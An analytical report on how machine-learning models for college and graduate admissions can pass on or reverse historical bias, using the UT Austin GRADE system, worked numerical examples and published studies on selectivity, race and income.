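Suppose two colleges have the same Barron's rating and each sends 100 applicants with identical grades. Group B makes up 80 of the first college's applicants and none of the second's. The committee ignores which college applicants attended and, as before, admits 30 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. It therefore admits 22 people from the first college and 30 from the second.

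A group-blind model that receives only the Barron's rating can't distinguish the colleges, so it gives everyone a score of 26 percent and passes on none of the bias. A model that receives the colleges' names, or each college's past admission rate, gives applicants from the first college 22 percent and those from the second 30 percent. Group B then averages 22 percent and group A 28.7 percent, so two-thirds of the 10-point penalty remains. This agrees with the earlier formula, because in this example the college's name explains two-thirds of the variation in group membership and the rating explains none of it.

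Ratings can also pass on much of a penalty against a group if they differ between groups. But given enough data, they can't pass on more of it than the institutions' names do, because anyone who knows the name can look up the rating.

Mougan and colleagues would call the difference between 22 and 30 irreducible bias, since collecting more files does not remove it. They distinguish it from reducible bias, the error that comes from judging a small category on a few cases. Their experiments encoded ethnicity itself, in data from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Target encoding produced narrower gaps between ethnic groups than one-hot encoding once they had pulled the averages of small groups toward the overall average or added random noise. Pulling the averages had little effect on one of their three types of model, gradient-boosted decision trees, but adding noise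 narrowed the gaps there too. They didn't test schools, where the effect would probably be weaker because a college reveals ethnicity only partly.

### How GRADE scored 714 institutions

GRADE, a model that predicted admissions to the computer science doctoral program at the University of Texas at Austin, combined two of these encodings, the past admission rate and a faculty list. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe it in *GRADE* as a logistic regression trained on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. Its other features included grades, scores on the GRE (the standard graduate entrance test), research area, preferred adviser and the wording of recommendation letters. The model had no information about publications, awards or who wrote the letters.

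The files contained the names of 714 undergraduate and graduate institutions, about two files for each, so using one column per institution was impractical. Waters and Miikkulainen instead gave each institution one number, an estimate of the log odds of admission for its past applicants. Log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the same scale as the score *z* in logistic regression. A value of zero means an even chance, and −2.2 means a 10 percent chance.

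With two files per institution, many raw admission rates would be 0 or 100 percent, and their log odds would be infinite. GRADE avoided this with a beta-binomial model, which starts every institution with *α* imaginary admissions and *β* imaginary rejections and then adds the real ones:

*score* = *ψ*(*α* + admitted) − *ψ*(*β* + rejected)

Here *ψ* is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. It rises by exactly 1/*x* between *x* and *x* + 1, so the score is easy to calculate by hand.

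Waters and Miikkulainen set *α* and *β* so that the starting rate matched the admission rate at institutions with no more than two applicants. With a hypothetical starting point of Beta(1, 9), meaning one imaginary admission and nine imaginary rejections, an institution with no past applicants scores *ψ*(1) − *ψ*(9), which is −2.718. If the committee has admitted 12 of 40 applicants from a college, the admissions add 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/12, or 3.103, to that score. The 28 rejections subtract 1/9 + 1/10 + ... + 1/36, or 1.457, so the college scores −1.07.

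| Past applicants from the institution | Score | Equivalent chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.72 | 6.2% |
| 1, admitted | −1.72 | 15.2% |
| 1, rejected | −2.83 | 5.6% |
| 40, of whom 2 admitted | −2.92 | 5.1% |
| 40, of whom 12 admitted | −1.07 | 25.5% |

(The first row is below 10 percent because the formula averages log odds, and very low rates pull that average down.)

A single admission moves a new institution's score by one point, nine times as far as a single rejection. Two rejections and no admissions give −2.93, almost the same score as 38 rejections and two admissions. The score of a typical institution in GRADE's files therefore depended heavily on whether the committee had happened to admit one applicant from it.

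At institutions with more applicants, the number can preserve past bias. Suppose the 40 applicants came from a women's college, and the committee admitted two of them but would have admitted 12 had they been men with the same files. The college's score is −2.92 when it should be −1.07. If the model gives this feature a weight of 1, the odds of admission for every later applicant from that college are less than a sixth of what they should be. An applicant who deserved a 30 percent chance gets about 6 percent, even though the model has no column for sex.

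The score also does not account for why past applicants were rejected. If the committee rejected most of a college's earlier applicants because of poor grades, a later applicant with excellent grades still gets the college's low score. One-hot encoding handles this better, because training fits each college's weight together with the weight for grades.

Mougan and colleagues also warn that when a category has only one member, target encoding gives it an average equal to that member's own label, so the label leaks into the feature. The imaginary applicants reduce this leakage but don't eliminate it, as the second and third rows of the table show. Waters and Miikkulainen don't mention leaving an applicant's own decision out of the score used in training. If they didn't leave it out, the feature would have looked more predictive than it was.

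They reported that the log odds of admission from an applicant's last school was among the model's highest-weighted features. They call it a "data-driven estimate of each school's reputation or quality", but strictly it estimates how often their own committee had admitted applicants from that school. That rate would depend on the school's quality, but also on any prejudice or snobbery in the committee's decisions.

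Waters and Miikkulainen also surveyed computer science professors who knew universities in various parts of the world and drew up lists of "elite" and "good" institutions. They labeled the rest "other", which grouped colleges the professors considered weak with ones they had never heard of. The model could also combine reputation with grades, GRE scores or research area, and it gave an extra boost to students with very high grades from elite universities. An applicant's college could therefore count several times in one score.

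### What a low score did to a file

GRADE converted each predicted probability into a score from 0 to 5, the scale reviewers used. In the 2013 season, 27 of the 588 applicants scored above 4.4 (likely admits), 148 fell in the middle, and 413 scored 3.83 or less (likely rejects). Only the middle group needed a full review.

For the other 440, a reviewer only had to check the model's score. A full review took about 20 minutes and a check about a fifth of that. Reviewers looked for information the model lacked, such as publications, the reputation of letter writers and "unusual home institutions", so Waters and Miikkulainen evidently knew that the college feature could be misleading. A reviewer who agreed with the model's score didn't need to enter one, and the model's score was used in the ranking. A reviewer who disagreed had to do a full review, which was much more work.

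The department's total reviewing time fell by an estimated 74 percent. GRADE predicted 87.1 percent of the 2013 decisions correctly, compared with 84.4 percent for a rule that rejects everyone. (Waters and Miikkulainen print 546 rejections alongside 92 admissions, but 588 applicants leave room for only 496, which is also the number that gives 84.4 percent.)

They also report that GRADE could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections, meaning applicants whom the model would have rejected but the committee admitted. Because the reviewers had seen the scores, this comparison would miss any good applicants whom they rejected because of those scores. The reviewers sometimes overruled the model. The largest disagreements were over files that GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4.

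### What zero weight on ethnicity can show

Waters and Miikkulainen also tried giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. The model assigned zero weight to all three, and the researchers concluded that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit".

To see whether that follows, we need to look at how GRADE set its weights. It used an L1 penalty, the kind found in lasso. The computer minimises

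*total log loss* + *λ* × (*sum of the absolute values of the weights*)

where log loss is the penalty for bad guesses described earlier and *λ* sets how much each unit of weight costs. A weight moves away from zero only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. In GRADE, 58 of 427 columns passed this test, and even an applicant's grades in an earlier graduate program did not.

If a column is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, its weight stays at zero unless the number of group members the committee admitted differs by more than *λ* from the number the rest of the model predicts. Waters and Miikkulainen chose *λ* by testing which value predicted best on held-back files. That is a sensible way to build a predictor, but it isn't designed to detect discrimination.

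Suppose *λ* is 5. If the rest of the model predicts 16 admissions among 100 women and the committee admitted 12, the column for women gets zero weight, even though the committee admitted a quarter fewer than predicted. If the model predicts three admissions from an ethnic group with 20 applicants, that group's column gets zero weight even if the committee rejected all 20. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, a 2024 textbook, explains that lasso tends to exclude variables whose effects are small but real.

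Correlated features make the test even weaker, because the rest of the model is trained on the same decisions. Suppose the two colleges with the same Barron's rating are among hundreds in a model that already gives full weight to each college's past admission rate. An unbiased committee would have admitted 24 of the 80 B applicants. The actual committee admitted 16, so bias led to eight fewer admissions. But the model predicts 22 percent for everyone from their college, or 17.6 of the 80. The college's low past admission rate therefore accounts for 6.4 of the eight missing admissions. Only 1.6 are left for the group column to explain, and with *λ* at 5 its weight is zero.

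This is lasso's tendency to drop one of two closely correlated features. Which one it drops can depend on the sample. According to *Random lasso* (2011), different samples from the same population are likely to yield different selections.

The three zeros are not equally strong evidence. The zero for national origin is the weakest, because GRADE already had the applicant's residency status and home institution, which together nearly reveal it. The zero for gender is stronger evidence. Except for women's colleges, an institution's name is a poor guide to an applicant's sex, so a heavy penalty on women would probably have produced a nonzero value for gender, unless the model applied it through the letters of recommendation instead.

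A committee that treated every group alike would also have produced zeros, so the result is consistent with a fair committee, a mildly biased one, or a biased one whose decisions other columns could explain. Even proof of equal treatment would not show that decisions rested on merit, because a committee can treat men and women identically and still favour famous colleges for their fame.

Waters and Miikkulainen could have run a better test by exempting the group columns from the L1 penalty and reporting the estimated effects with their margins of error. They could also have compared GRADE's average scores for each group.

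### Retraining on decisions the model influenced

Waters and Miikkulainen expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions added to its training data, but those decisions would no longer be independent of the model. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this an ML model feedback loop, in which decisions change the data used for future training. In medicine, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes how clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the outcomes that later models learn from. The loop is shorter in admissions because the committee's decision is itself the label.

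In the invented example, a college with no past applicants starts at −2.72. Suppose 40 people apply from it over several years. If their files all got full reviews, the committee would admit eight of them and the college's score would rise to −1.56. But the low starting score helps put their files in the "likely reject" pile, where reviewers spend a few minutes on each, and the committee admits two. At the next retraining, the college's score falls to −2.92. There was no data on the college at first, but the 40 decisions now look like solid evidence against it.

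Accuracy figures wouldn't reveal the problem, because if reviewers increasingly agree with the model, its predictions match their decisions better. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), classifiers retrained on data that included their own predictions similarly became more accurate and more biased.

A mild version of the loop started before GRADE's full launch. In a 2012 trial, reviewers didn't see GRADE's scores, but a file got no second review if GRADE predicted rejection and the first reviewer favoured it. The 2012 decisions then became part of the training data for 2013. It is unclear how far the loop went after that. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the university declined to say whether it had stored applicants' data to retrain the system.

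The loop also depends on the model's scores swaying reviewers, and the best experiment found that they didn't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 cycle. The researchers built two similarly accurate models from slightly different past data and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet showing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

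This is reassuring about scores that officers read alongside a complete file. At that university, no score could advance, eliminate or reroute an applicant by itself. GRADE's score, however, determined how much of the file a reviewer had to read, and an officer can't weigh a strong essay or letter they haven't read against a low score. A department that wanted to keep such a system could send a random sample of low-scoring files for full review with the scores hidden, and retrain the model only on those files.

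### Criticism and withdrawal in 2020

Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until Waters and Miikkulainen agreed to present it to physicists at the University of Maryland on December 1, 2020. The day before the presentation, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised it on Twitter, and the criticism spread widely.

Inside Higher Ed reported that month that critics thought race and gender could enter through other features, and that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. The second objection is plausible because a historically Black university that wasn't on the faculty's lists would have counted as "other", and if it had sent few applicants, its score would have stayed near the default. But nobody has published the scores GRADE gave to such institutions, so the objection remains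 unproven. Manish Raghavan, then a doctoral student at Cornell who studied algorithmic bias, was surprised that no one seemed to have audited how scores differed between groups.

Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, said the model built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted the human check, because a reviewer who knows that an algorithm rated an applicant low will read the file differently.

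Miikkulainen told The Register that "the process did not add biases", as far as they could measure, and cited the zero weights. He said few techniques for measuring bias were available in 2013. The claim that GRADE added no bias is more modest than the 2013 paper's conclusion about merit, and easier to defend for a system meant to copy the committee. But it doesn't address Rolston's complaint, which was about copying bias, or the effect of reading 413 people's applications more briefly.

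While the two were still speaking at Maryland, the department announced on Twitter that it had phased out GRADE, citing the potential for such systems to encode bias. The university then gave Texas Standard a different reason, saying that changes in the data and software had made GRADE hard to maintain. It said the department had used GRADE between the 2013 and 2019 academic years and stopped in early 2020. It added that GRADE had never made decisions, since at least one faculty member evaluated applicants at every stage. Miikkulainen told The Register that the university had no plans to use another machine-learning system on applications.

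## When does biased history not produce a biased model?

GRADE learned to predict the committee's decisions. A model that instead learns from how students performed after admission can score a group's new applicants higher the more harshly the committee treated that group in the past. Rambachan and Roth proved this for a simple model of a prejudiced decision-maker and called it "bias reversal".

### A higher bar for one group

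In admissions terms, their decision-maker is a committee with two kinds of information about each applicant. Some of it goes into the data, such as grades, test scores and the name of a college. The rest doesn't, such as the impression an applicant makes in an interview. The committee combines both into an accurate estimate of the applicant's chance of doing well, and applies this rule:

admit if *estimate* ≥ *c* + *τ* × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

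Here *c* is the ordinary bar and *τ* is the extra amount the committee demands of group B.

Suppose 400 applicants from each group have identical recorded files. After interviews, the committee sorts each group into four sets of 100, whose chances of earning good grades are 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent. The average is 60 percent in both groups. The bar for group A is 40 percent, so the committee admits 300 A applicants, of whom 210 (70 percent) do well. The table shows the score that a B applicant with this file would get from models trained on three different labels.

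| Bar for group B | B applicants admitted | Good grades, admitted students only | Committee's decision | Good grades, rejected applicants counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 40% (same as A) | 300 | 70% | 75% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 200 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 100 | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

Group A's scores are always those in the second row. If the bar for B is 60 percent, a model trained on grades gives a B applicant 80 percent and an A applicant with the same file 70 percent. A model trained on decisions gives the B applicant 50 percent and the A applicant 75 percent.

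A model that predicts grades receives only the recorded file, so its best prediction for B applicants with a given file is the success rate of those the committee admitted. Because the committee's estimates are accurate, that rate equals the average of the estimates that cleared the bar. A higher bar removes the lowest estimates from the average, so the prediction can only rise or stay the same. Rejected applicants don't lower the average because they have no grades.

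The other two labels give the opposite result. A higher bar can only turn admissions into rejections, so a model that predicts decisions must score the group lower or the same. If rejected applicants count as failures, each extra rejection replaces a possible success with a certain failure. In both cases prejudice changes the labels themselves, whereas in a model that learns only from admitted students' grades, prejudice changes which students are in the data without changing their labels.

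A developer can easily record rejected applicants as failures by mistake, for example by joining a table of applications to a table of graduates and filling the blanks with zeros. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same problem in hospitals, where patients who never had a diagnostic test count as healthy and some groups get tested less than others. They warn that a model trained naively on such labels could amplify the bias.

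The top row of the table shows a committee that favours group B. The model trained on the committee's decisions inherits this preference, scoring B applicants at 100 percent and A applicants at 75 percent. The model trained on grades reverses it, scoring B applicants at 60 percent and A applicants at 70 percent, although the two groups are equally promising. American colleges may hold files like this from before 2023, when the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions. If a college switched from predicting decisions to predicting grades on those files, it could hurt the applicants its committee had once helped.

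The theorem compares a harsher committee with a milder one, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting model is fair. If worse schooling had lowered group B's chances, a reversal might narrow the gap in scores without closing it.

### What the reversal depends on

Suppose first that the committee had no information beyond the recorded file. It would treat all B applicants with the same file alike, so those it admitted would be typical of everyone in the group with that file. Their grades would give the right average for that file, however prejudiced the committee was. If the committee rejected every B applicant with a given file, the model would have no grades to learn from and would have to extrapolate.

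Rambachan and Roth show that the result holds even if the committee's estimates contain random errors, as long as the errors are unrelated to an applicant's real promise and follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve.

The result is less likely to hold if the committee judges one group less accurately than the other. In the model, discrimination is taste-based, meaning the committee judges group B correctly but demands more of it anyway. Suppose the committee doesn't know the referees who write for B applicants and can't distinguish a strong letter from a polite one. It admits 200 of the 400 B applicants more or less at random. About 60 percent of them do well, compared with 70 percent of the admitted A applicants, so a model trained on grades also scores B lower, and changing the label hasn't reversed anything. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or noisier judgements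 of one group, may lead to different conclusions. This is a serious qualification for earlier institutions, because a committee is likely to know least about the colleges that send it few applicants.

The outcome must also be unbiased. If instructors marked group B so harshly that its students lost a quarter of their good grades, the 80 percent in the third row would fall to 60, below group A's 70.

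Rambachan and Roth tested the mechanism on data from police searches in New York, not admissions data. From records of more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013, they used those of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians. Prejudice here means a lower bar for searching Black pedestrians, so it produces more labels for that group, not fewer. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models, as a stand-in for the committee's unrecorded impressions. Then they "undid" some of the searches to imitate different degrees of bias, keeping half each time and raising the Black share of those kept from 80 to 95 percent.

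As the artificial bias grew, a model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more there. This shows that the reversal can occur with ordinary logistic regression and real features. It can't show how often real prejudice has the form the theorem requires, because the prejudice in the experiment was artificial.

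### When the model doesn't receive group

The models so far have had group membership as an input. The next example leaves it out. It uses the earlier population of 800 A applicants and 200 B applicants, in which 60 percent of the A applicants and 20 percent of the B applicants attended selective colleges. Within each group at each type of college, applicants are split evenly among the four levels of promise. The bars are again 40 percent for A and 60 percent for B.

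| Applicants' earlier college | Admitted | Admission rate | Good grades among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 380 of 520 | 73.1% | 268 of 380 (70.5%) |
| Less selective | 320 of 480 | 66.7% | 232 of 320 (72.5%) |

A group-blind model trained on decisions adds 6.4 points for applicants from selective colleges, while one trained on grades subtracts 2. College type is unrelated to promise in this population, and the committee ignored it, so both weights come entirely from the committee's prejudice against B. The same history can therefore make the weight on selectivity positive or negative, depending on whether the model is trained on decisions or grades.

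In this case the reversal is weaker but still present, with B applicants averaging 72.1 percent and A applicants 71.3. It would disappear if the committee had set a higher standard only for B applicants from selective colleges. The success rate at those colleges would still be 70.5 percent, but at the others it would be 70. Most applicants from selective colleges belong to A, so the higher rate would apply mostly to A applicants, and A's average would be slightly above B's.

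Rambachan and Roth's general rule is that the direction of the bias depends on whether the marginal applicant, the one a slightly higher bar would exclude, resembles the average member of group B or group A. If the features reveal group perfectly, the full reversal returns. This contradicts the usual assumption that a model able to reconstruct race must be worse for minorities. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race could sometimes reduce discrimination.

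### Who pays for an inflated score

The score of 80 percent for a group B applicant is still too high, because the true average is 60. The model scores new group B applicants as if they were like the exceptional ones admitted by a prejudiced committee. Group A's score of 70 percent is also too high, but by less.

Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, calculates what this costs a firm that hires from a disadvantaged group, gaining from each qualified worker and losing on each unqualified one. The firm's profit from a model trained on outcomes falls steadily as the prejudice in the old records rises. Above a certain level of prejudice, the firm makes more profit with a model trained on the biased decisions, provided that hiring everyone would lose money.

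The extreme case shows why this is a weak argument for inheriting bias. When the records reflect extreme prejudice against a group, the outcome-trained model scores everyone in the group near 100 percent, and the firm hires them all at a loss. The decision-trained model scores them all near zero, and the firm avoids the loss by hiring nobody from the group. Jin's result also rests on an assumption about the applicants on whom the two models disagree. It held in simulations with several common distributions, but Jin didn't prove it in general.

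When inflated scores lead a college to admit students, the college can use their grades to correct the model. If it admitted all 400 B applicants in the example because of their high scores, it would find that 60 percent did well, and the next version of the model would reflect that. If a group's scores are too low, the college rejects its applicants and never sees the grades that could correct the mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show mathematically that naive solutions don't guarantee fairness over time when outcomes exist only for people who were selected. Their alternative combines the observed outcomes with predictions of the missing ones. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system with access to every true outcome.

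### Do grades and graduation solve the problem?

Two studies of American students show how models trained on student outcomes behave. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. Their dataset included 15,244 students who went on to four-year colleges, but the main results exclude those with missing data. The label was whether a student had earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of expected high school graduation. The 27 features included grades, family background and high school characteristics such as the share of pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

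The researchers trained four types of model on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 30 random splits. The models were right about 77 percent of the time on average. Their errors differed by group, as the results for one type, a random forest, show:

| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
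|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |

Gándara and colleagues found that a 16-point gap between white and Black students' graduation rates became a 24-point gap in predictions. They also tried four techniques for reducing such disparities, and none eliminated them. The most effective technique added a fairness requirement to training. Giving extra weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups barely helped, which suggests that the scarcity of these students in the data wasn't the main cause of the disparities.

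They treat the unequal errors as algorithmic bias, and warn that a college using such a model for admissions might turn away minority students who would have graduated. That danger is real, but unequal errors don't prove that any individual score is wrong. Suppose a model gives every student a score of either 80 or 40 percent, both scores are accurate for both groups, and the cut-off is 50. In a group where 75 of 100 students score 80, 70 will graduate, and the model will have predicted failure for 10 of those graduates, or 14 percent. In a group where only 50 of 100 score 80, 60 will graduate, and it will have predicted failure for 20 of them, or 33 percent. A difference in preparation can produce this pattern even if no committee has mistreated the second group.

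*Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The study comes from ACT, which runs one of the two main US admissions tests, and covers 4,711 students who finished high school in 2021 and entered ten public universities in one southern state. Sanchez used logistic regressions, with and without race as a predictor, to predict whether a student would earn a first-year grade average of C or better. The models were trained on 3,298 students and tested on the other 1,413.

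| Measure | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all students | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy, African American students | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy, family income below $36,000 | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| AUC | 0.788 | 0.791 |

Removing race barely reduced accuracy, and it improved one of five fairness ratios for African American students. With race included, among students who went on to fall short of a C, the model was much less likely to predict a C for African American students than for white students. Without race, the ratio between these two rates moved inside the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Sanchez treats as acceptable. A more complex model, a set of decision trees trained on reweighted data, did slightly worse for African American students than either regression.

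These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The published error rates imply that about 83 percent of the test students earned a C or better, so predicting success for everyone would have been about as accurate as either regression. The error rates also imply that the models predicted success for about 95 percent of students. Most fairness ratios will be close to 1 if nearly everyone gets the same prediction. A college that has to reject most of its applicants would set a far stricter cut-off, and the study doesn't show what would happen at that cut-off.

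The weights are more informative about earlier institutions. Sanchez's model without race still included an obvious racial proxy, the percentage of white students at each applicant's high school, but the proxy's weight was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.060. Removing race raised this weight by 0.025 and the weight on the ACT score from 0.429 to 0.453. Both weights moved in the direction that omitted-variable bias predicts, but by less than their margins of error. In this population, then, the school's racial make-up added little to the prediction once the model had grades, test scores and income.

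Both studies have outcomes only for students who enrolled. Sanchez also had to drop the quarter of students who hadn't reported family income. ACT has an interest in the finding that its own score gave the fairest results of the academic measures tested. Neither study had a record of committee decisions, so neither can show whether a model inherited or reversed past prejudice.

### Unequal preparation and faulty measurement

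Switching to later outcomes doesn't resolve what the features measure. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) uses simulated college applicants to separate two possibilities. This work was first published with colleagues in 2023. Both versions of the simulation assume that SAT scores differ between groups and that the groups would be equally skilled in a world without bias.

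In one version, the test scores are accurate and the groups differ in skill by the time they apply. Baumann calls this historical bias, but in this report's terms it is unequal prior opportunity. Withholding group membership from the model did not change its predictions, because the test scores already captured the difference in skill. Forcing equal admission rates removed the gap but reduced accuracy, and the reduction grew with the difference in preparation.

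In the other version, the groups are equally skilled but the test understates one group's skill. Suppose the test takes 50 points off every B applicant's score. A model that is given each applicant's group can learn from later outcomes that a B applicant with 1,200 does as well as an A applicant with 1,250, and adjust. A blind model has to treat a score of 1,200 the same way for both groups. In Baumann's simulation, the model with group stayed fair and lost a little accuracy, while the blind model became unfair on every measure and also lost accuracy.

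Institutional selectivity could fit either description. If less selective colleges taught B applicants less, a lower score reflects a real difference in preparation, and hiding group from the model changes little. But if able B applicants often chose a cheaper college near home, selectivity understates their ability, and a blind model can't learn to correct for this as a model given group could.

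Baumann also simulated loan data with a faulty label, in which recorded repayments understated women's creditworthiness, much as harsh marking would understate students' learning. This time, blinding the model to sex removed the bias completely, but only because none of the remaining features varied with sex. Selectivity may well vary with group, in which case a blinded admissions model would still reproduce part of the marking penalty through it. Corrections that equalised error rates failed because they relied on the same faulty records.

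A developer couldn't tell from the labels alone whether historical bias or measurement bias had occurred. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses Baumann's method of generating data, notes that the two are mathematically equivalent when they affect the label. Low grades for group B would look the same whether its students had learned less or their instructors had marked them down.

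## Does institutional selectivity track group membership, and do committees reward it?

For a model to pass on a group's disadvantage by rewarding selectivity, members of the group must attend selective institutions less often than other applicants. The committee must also have rewarded selectivity, either directly or through something correlated with it, such as test scores.

### Who attends selective colleges

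The link between institutional selectivity and group membership is well documented for family income. *Diversifying Society's Leaders* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked American parents' tax records to their children's test scores and college attendance and, for several colleges, to internal admissions files. It focuses on the classes that entered between 2010 and 2015 at 12 "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League colleges plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Children from the richest 1 percent of families, with incomes above $611,000, were more than twice as likely to attend one of these colleges as middle-class children (family incomes of $91,000 to $114,000) with comparable SAT or ACT scores.

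An Ivy-Plus degree is probably a stronger sign of income than that ratio suggests, because richer children also have higher SAT scores on average, and graduate applications seldom include the scores needed to adjust for this.

Admissions decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in attendance. The colleges admitted applicants from the top 1 percent at a rate 58 percent higher than that of middle-class applicants with the same scores. Chetty and colleagues attribute 46 percent of that advantage to preferences for the children of alumni, 24 percent to recruiting athletes and 31 percent to higher ratings for non-academic qualities such as leadership and extracurricular activities. The children of alumni had no better chance of admission than others at Ivy-Plus colleges their parents hadn't attended, so unmeasured strengths probably don't explain their advantage.

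A graduate committee that favors applicants with Ivy-Plus degrees therefore also indirectly rewards the preference that undergraduate admissions offices give to applicants from alumni families. A model trained on the committee's decisions does the same.

By contrast, the nine highly selective public flagships in the study, including Berkeley and Michigan, admitted rich and poor applicants with the same scores at almost identical rates. Children from the top 1 percent were still 62 percent more likely than middle-class children to apply. A selectivity index that puts Berkeley and Duke in the same category would hide the difference in how they admit students.

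There is much less evidence on race. The figures from Chetty and colleagues are about income. Young, Tollefson and Caballero (2023), in *Making graduate admissions in physics more equitable*, state that students at more selective colleges tend to be less diverse and more affluent than college students in general. Posselt, Hernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Metrics First, Diversity Later*, argue that a preference for selective colleges favours white, male and wealthy applicants, because groups attend these colleges at different rates. Both articles mention the racial pattern as background and do not measure it.

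A particular model learns only from the people who applied to one program, so even exact national figures would not establish whether selectivity tracks group membership in its data. *Investigating institutional influence on graduate program admissions* (Mikkelsen, Young and Caballero, 2020) examined applications to physics programs at five Midwestern universities. The median applicant came from a department with 27 to 30 bachelor's graduates a year, while the median American physics department had eight. Part of that difference arises because large departments have more students who could apply, but it shows that an applicant pool can differ greatly from the country's colleges.

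The size of a group also limits how well membership in it can be inferred from selectivity. Black applicants sent about 1 percent of the 2,904 applications that Posselt and colleagues collected from six physics programs. Suppose half of a program's applicants attended selective colleges, and none of the Black applicants did. Black applicants would make up only 2 percent of the other half. College type would then explain about 1 percent of the variation in who is Black, and by the earlier formula a group-blind model would pass on about 1 percent of any penalty aimed at Black applicants. If the committee instead gave a bonus to applicants from selective colleges, the model would pass on the whole bonus, and no Black applicant would receive it. For a group this small, a committee's preference for selective colleges is a much greater danger than a model's use of selectivity as a proxy for race.

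### Private high schools and non-academic ratings

For undergraduate applicants, the earlier institution is a high school. Chetty and colleagues compared applicants with the same test scores, demographics and parental income, excluding children of alumni. They found that Ivy-Plus colleges admitted applicants from non-religious private high schools at twice the rate of those from public high schools in affluent neighbourhoods.

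Admissions officers gave the two sets of applicants similar academic ratings but gave the private school applicants much higher non-academic ratings. Since children from the top 1 percent are much more likely to attend private schools, the non-academic ratings widened the income gap in admissions.

It is reasonable to infer that the schools produce the difference in these rates and ratings, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A private school may offer more clubs to lead and write fuller recommendations, or it may have chosen pupils who were already interested in such activities. The comparison also doesn't show that admissions officers liked the schools' names, and "private" doesn't mean "selective". A model that received the type of high school but not the non-academic ratings would still give private schools a large positive weight, whatever the reason for their applicants' success.

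Chetty and colleagues also checked whether the favoured credentials predicted success after college, measured by very high earnings, entry to an elite graduate school and jobs at prestigious firms. After they adjusted for the college attended, applicants with higher non-academic ratings did no better than comparable applicants, and neither did athletes or alumni children. Test scores and academic ratings did predict success. The non-academic advantage of private school applicants therefore looks more like a preference than a sign of later success. A college could reply that it wants good musicians and student leaders for what they add to campus life, which these outcomes don't measure.

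### Does a famous college help with graduate school?

The same study has some of the best evidence on how college selectivity affects graduate school attendance. Chetty and colleagues compared people who got into an Ivy-Plus college from its waiting list with those who didn't, because comparing Ivy-Plus graduates with everyone else would mix up the effect of the college with the qualities of its students. Other Ivy-Plus colleges were no more likely to admit those who got in than those who didn't, which suggests that chance or one college's particular needs separated the two groups. They estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average highly selective public flagship nearly doubles a student's chance of attending an elite graduate school.

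Graduate committees may be rewarding the college's name, but Ivy-Plus students may also get better research training, get letters from better-known professors, or apply to elite programs more often. Their average earnings hardly rose, which counts against a large general gain in skill, though earnings are a poor measure of preparation for research.

For the book *Inside Graduate Admissions* (2016), the education researcher Julie Posselt observed committees and interviewed faculty in 10 top-ranked doctoral programs, according to the Pullias Center's profile *Julie Posselt*. Posselt and colleagues write that professors drew up short lists largely from grades and GRE scores, and read the grades in light of the college's reputation and the rigour of its curriculum. The professors considered an applicant's contribution to diversity only after this first cut.

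According to an interview with Posselt in HuffPost, committee members often asked colleagues about the quality of colleges they didn't know. In *Gatekeeping Reconsidered*, Posselt ranks college reputation, grades and GRE scores as the three strongest determinants of access to graduate school, and argues that prestige doesn't reliably predict who will finish a PhD. *In grad school admissions, whom you know still matters a lot*, by Ju, reports that Posselt later found that the prestige of an applicant's college or recommenders could tip the decision at highly ranked programs.

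Observation shows that professors talked about reputation and used it, but not how many decisions it changed. It also can't fully separate a preference for prestige from a judgment about preparation. A professor who discounts an A from an unfamiliar college may simply prefer prestigious colleges, or may be making a sensible guess about how hard the course was. Asking a colleague about the teaching there suggests at least some interest in how well the applicant was prepared.

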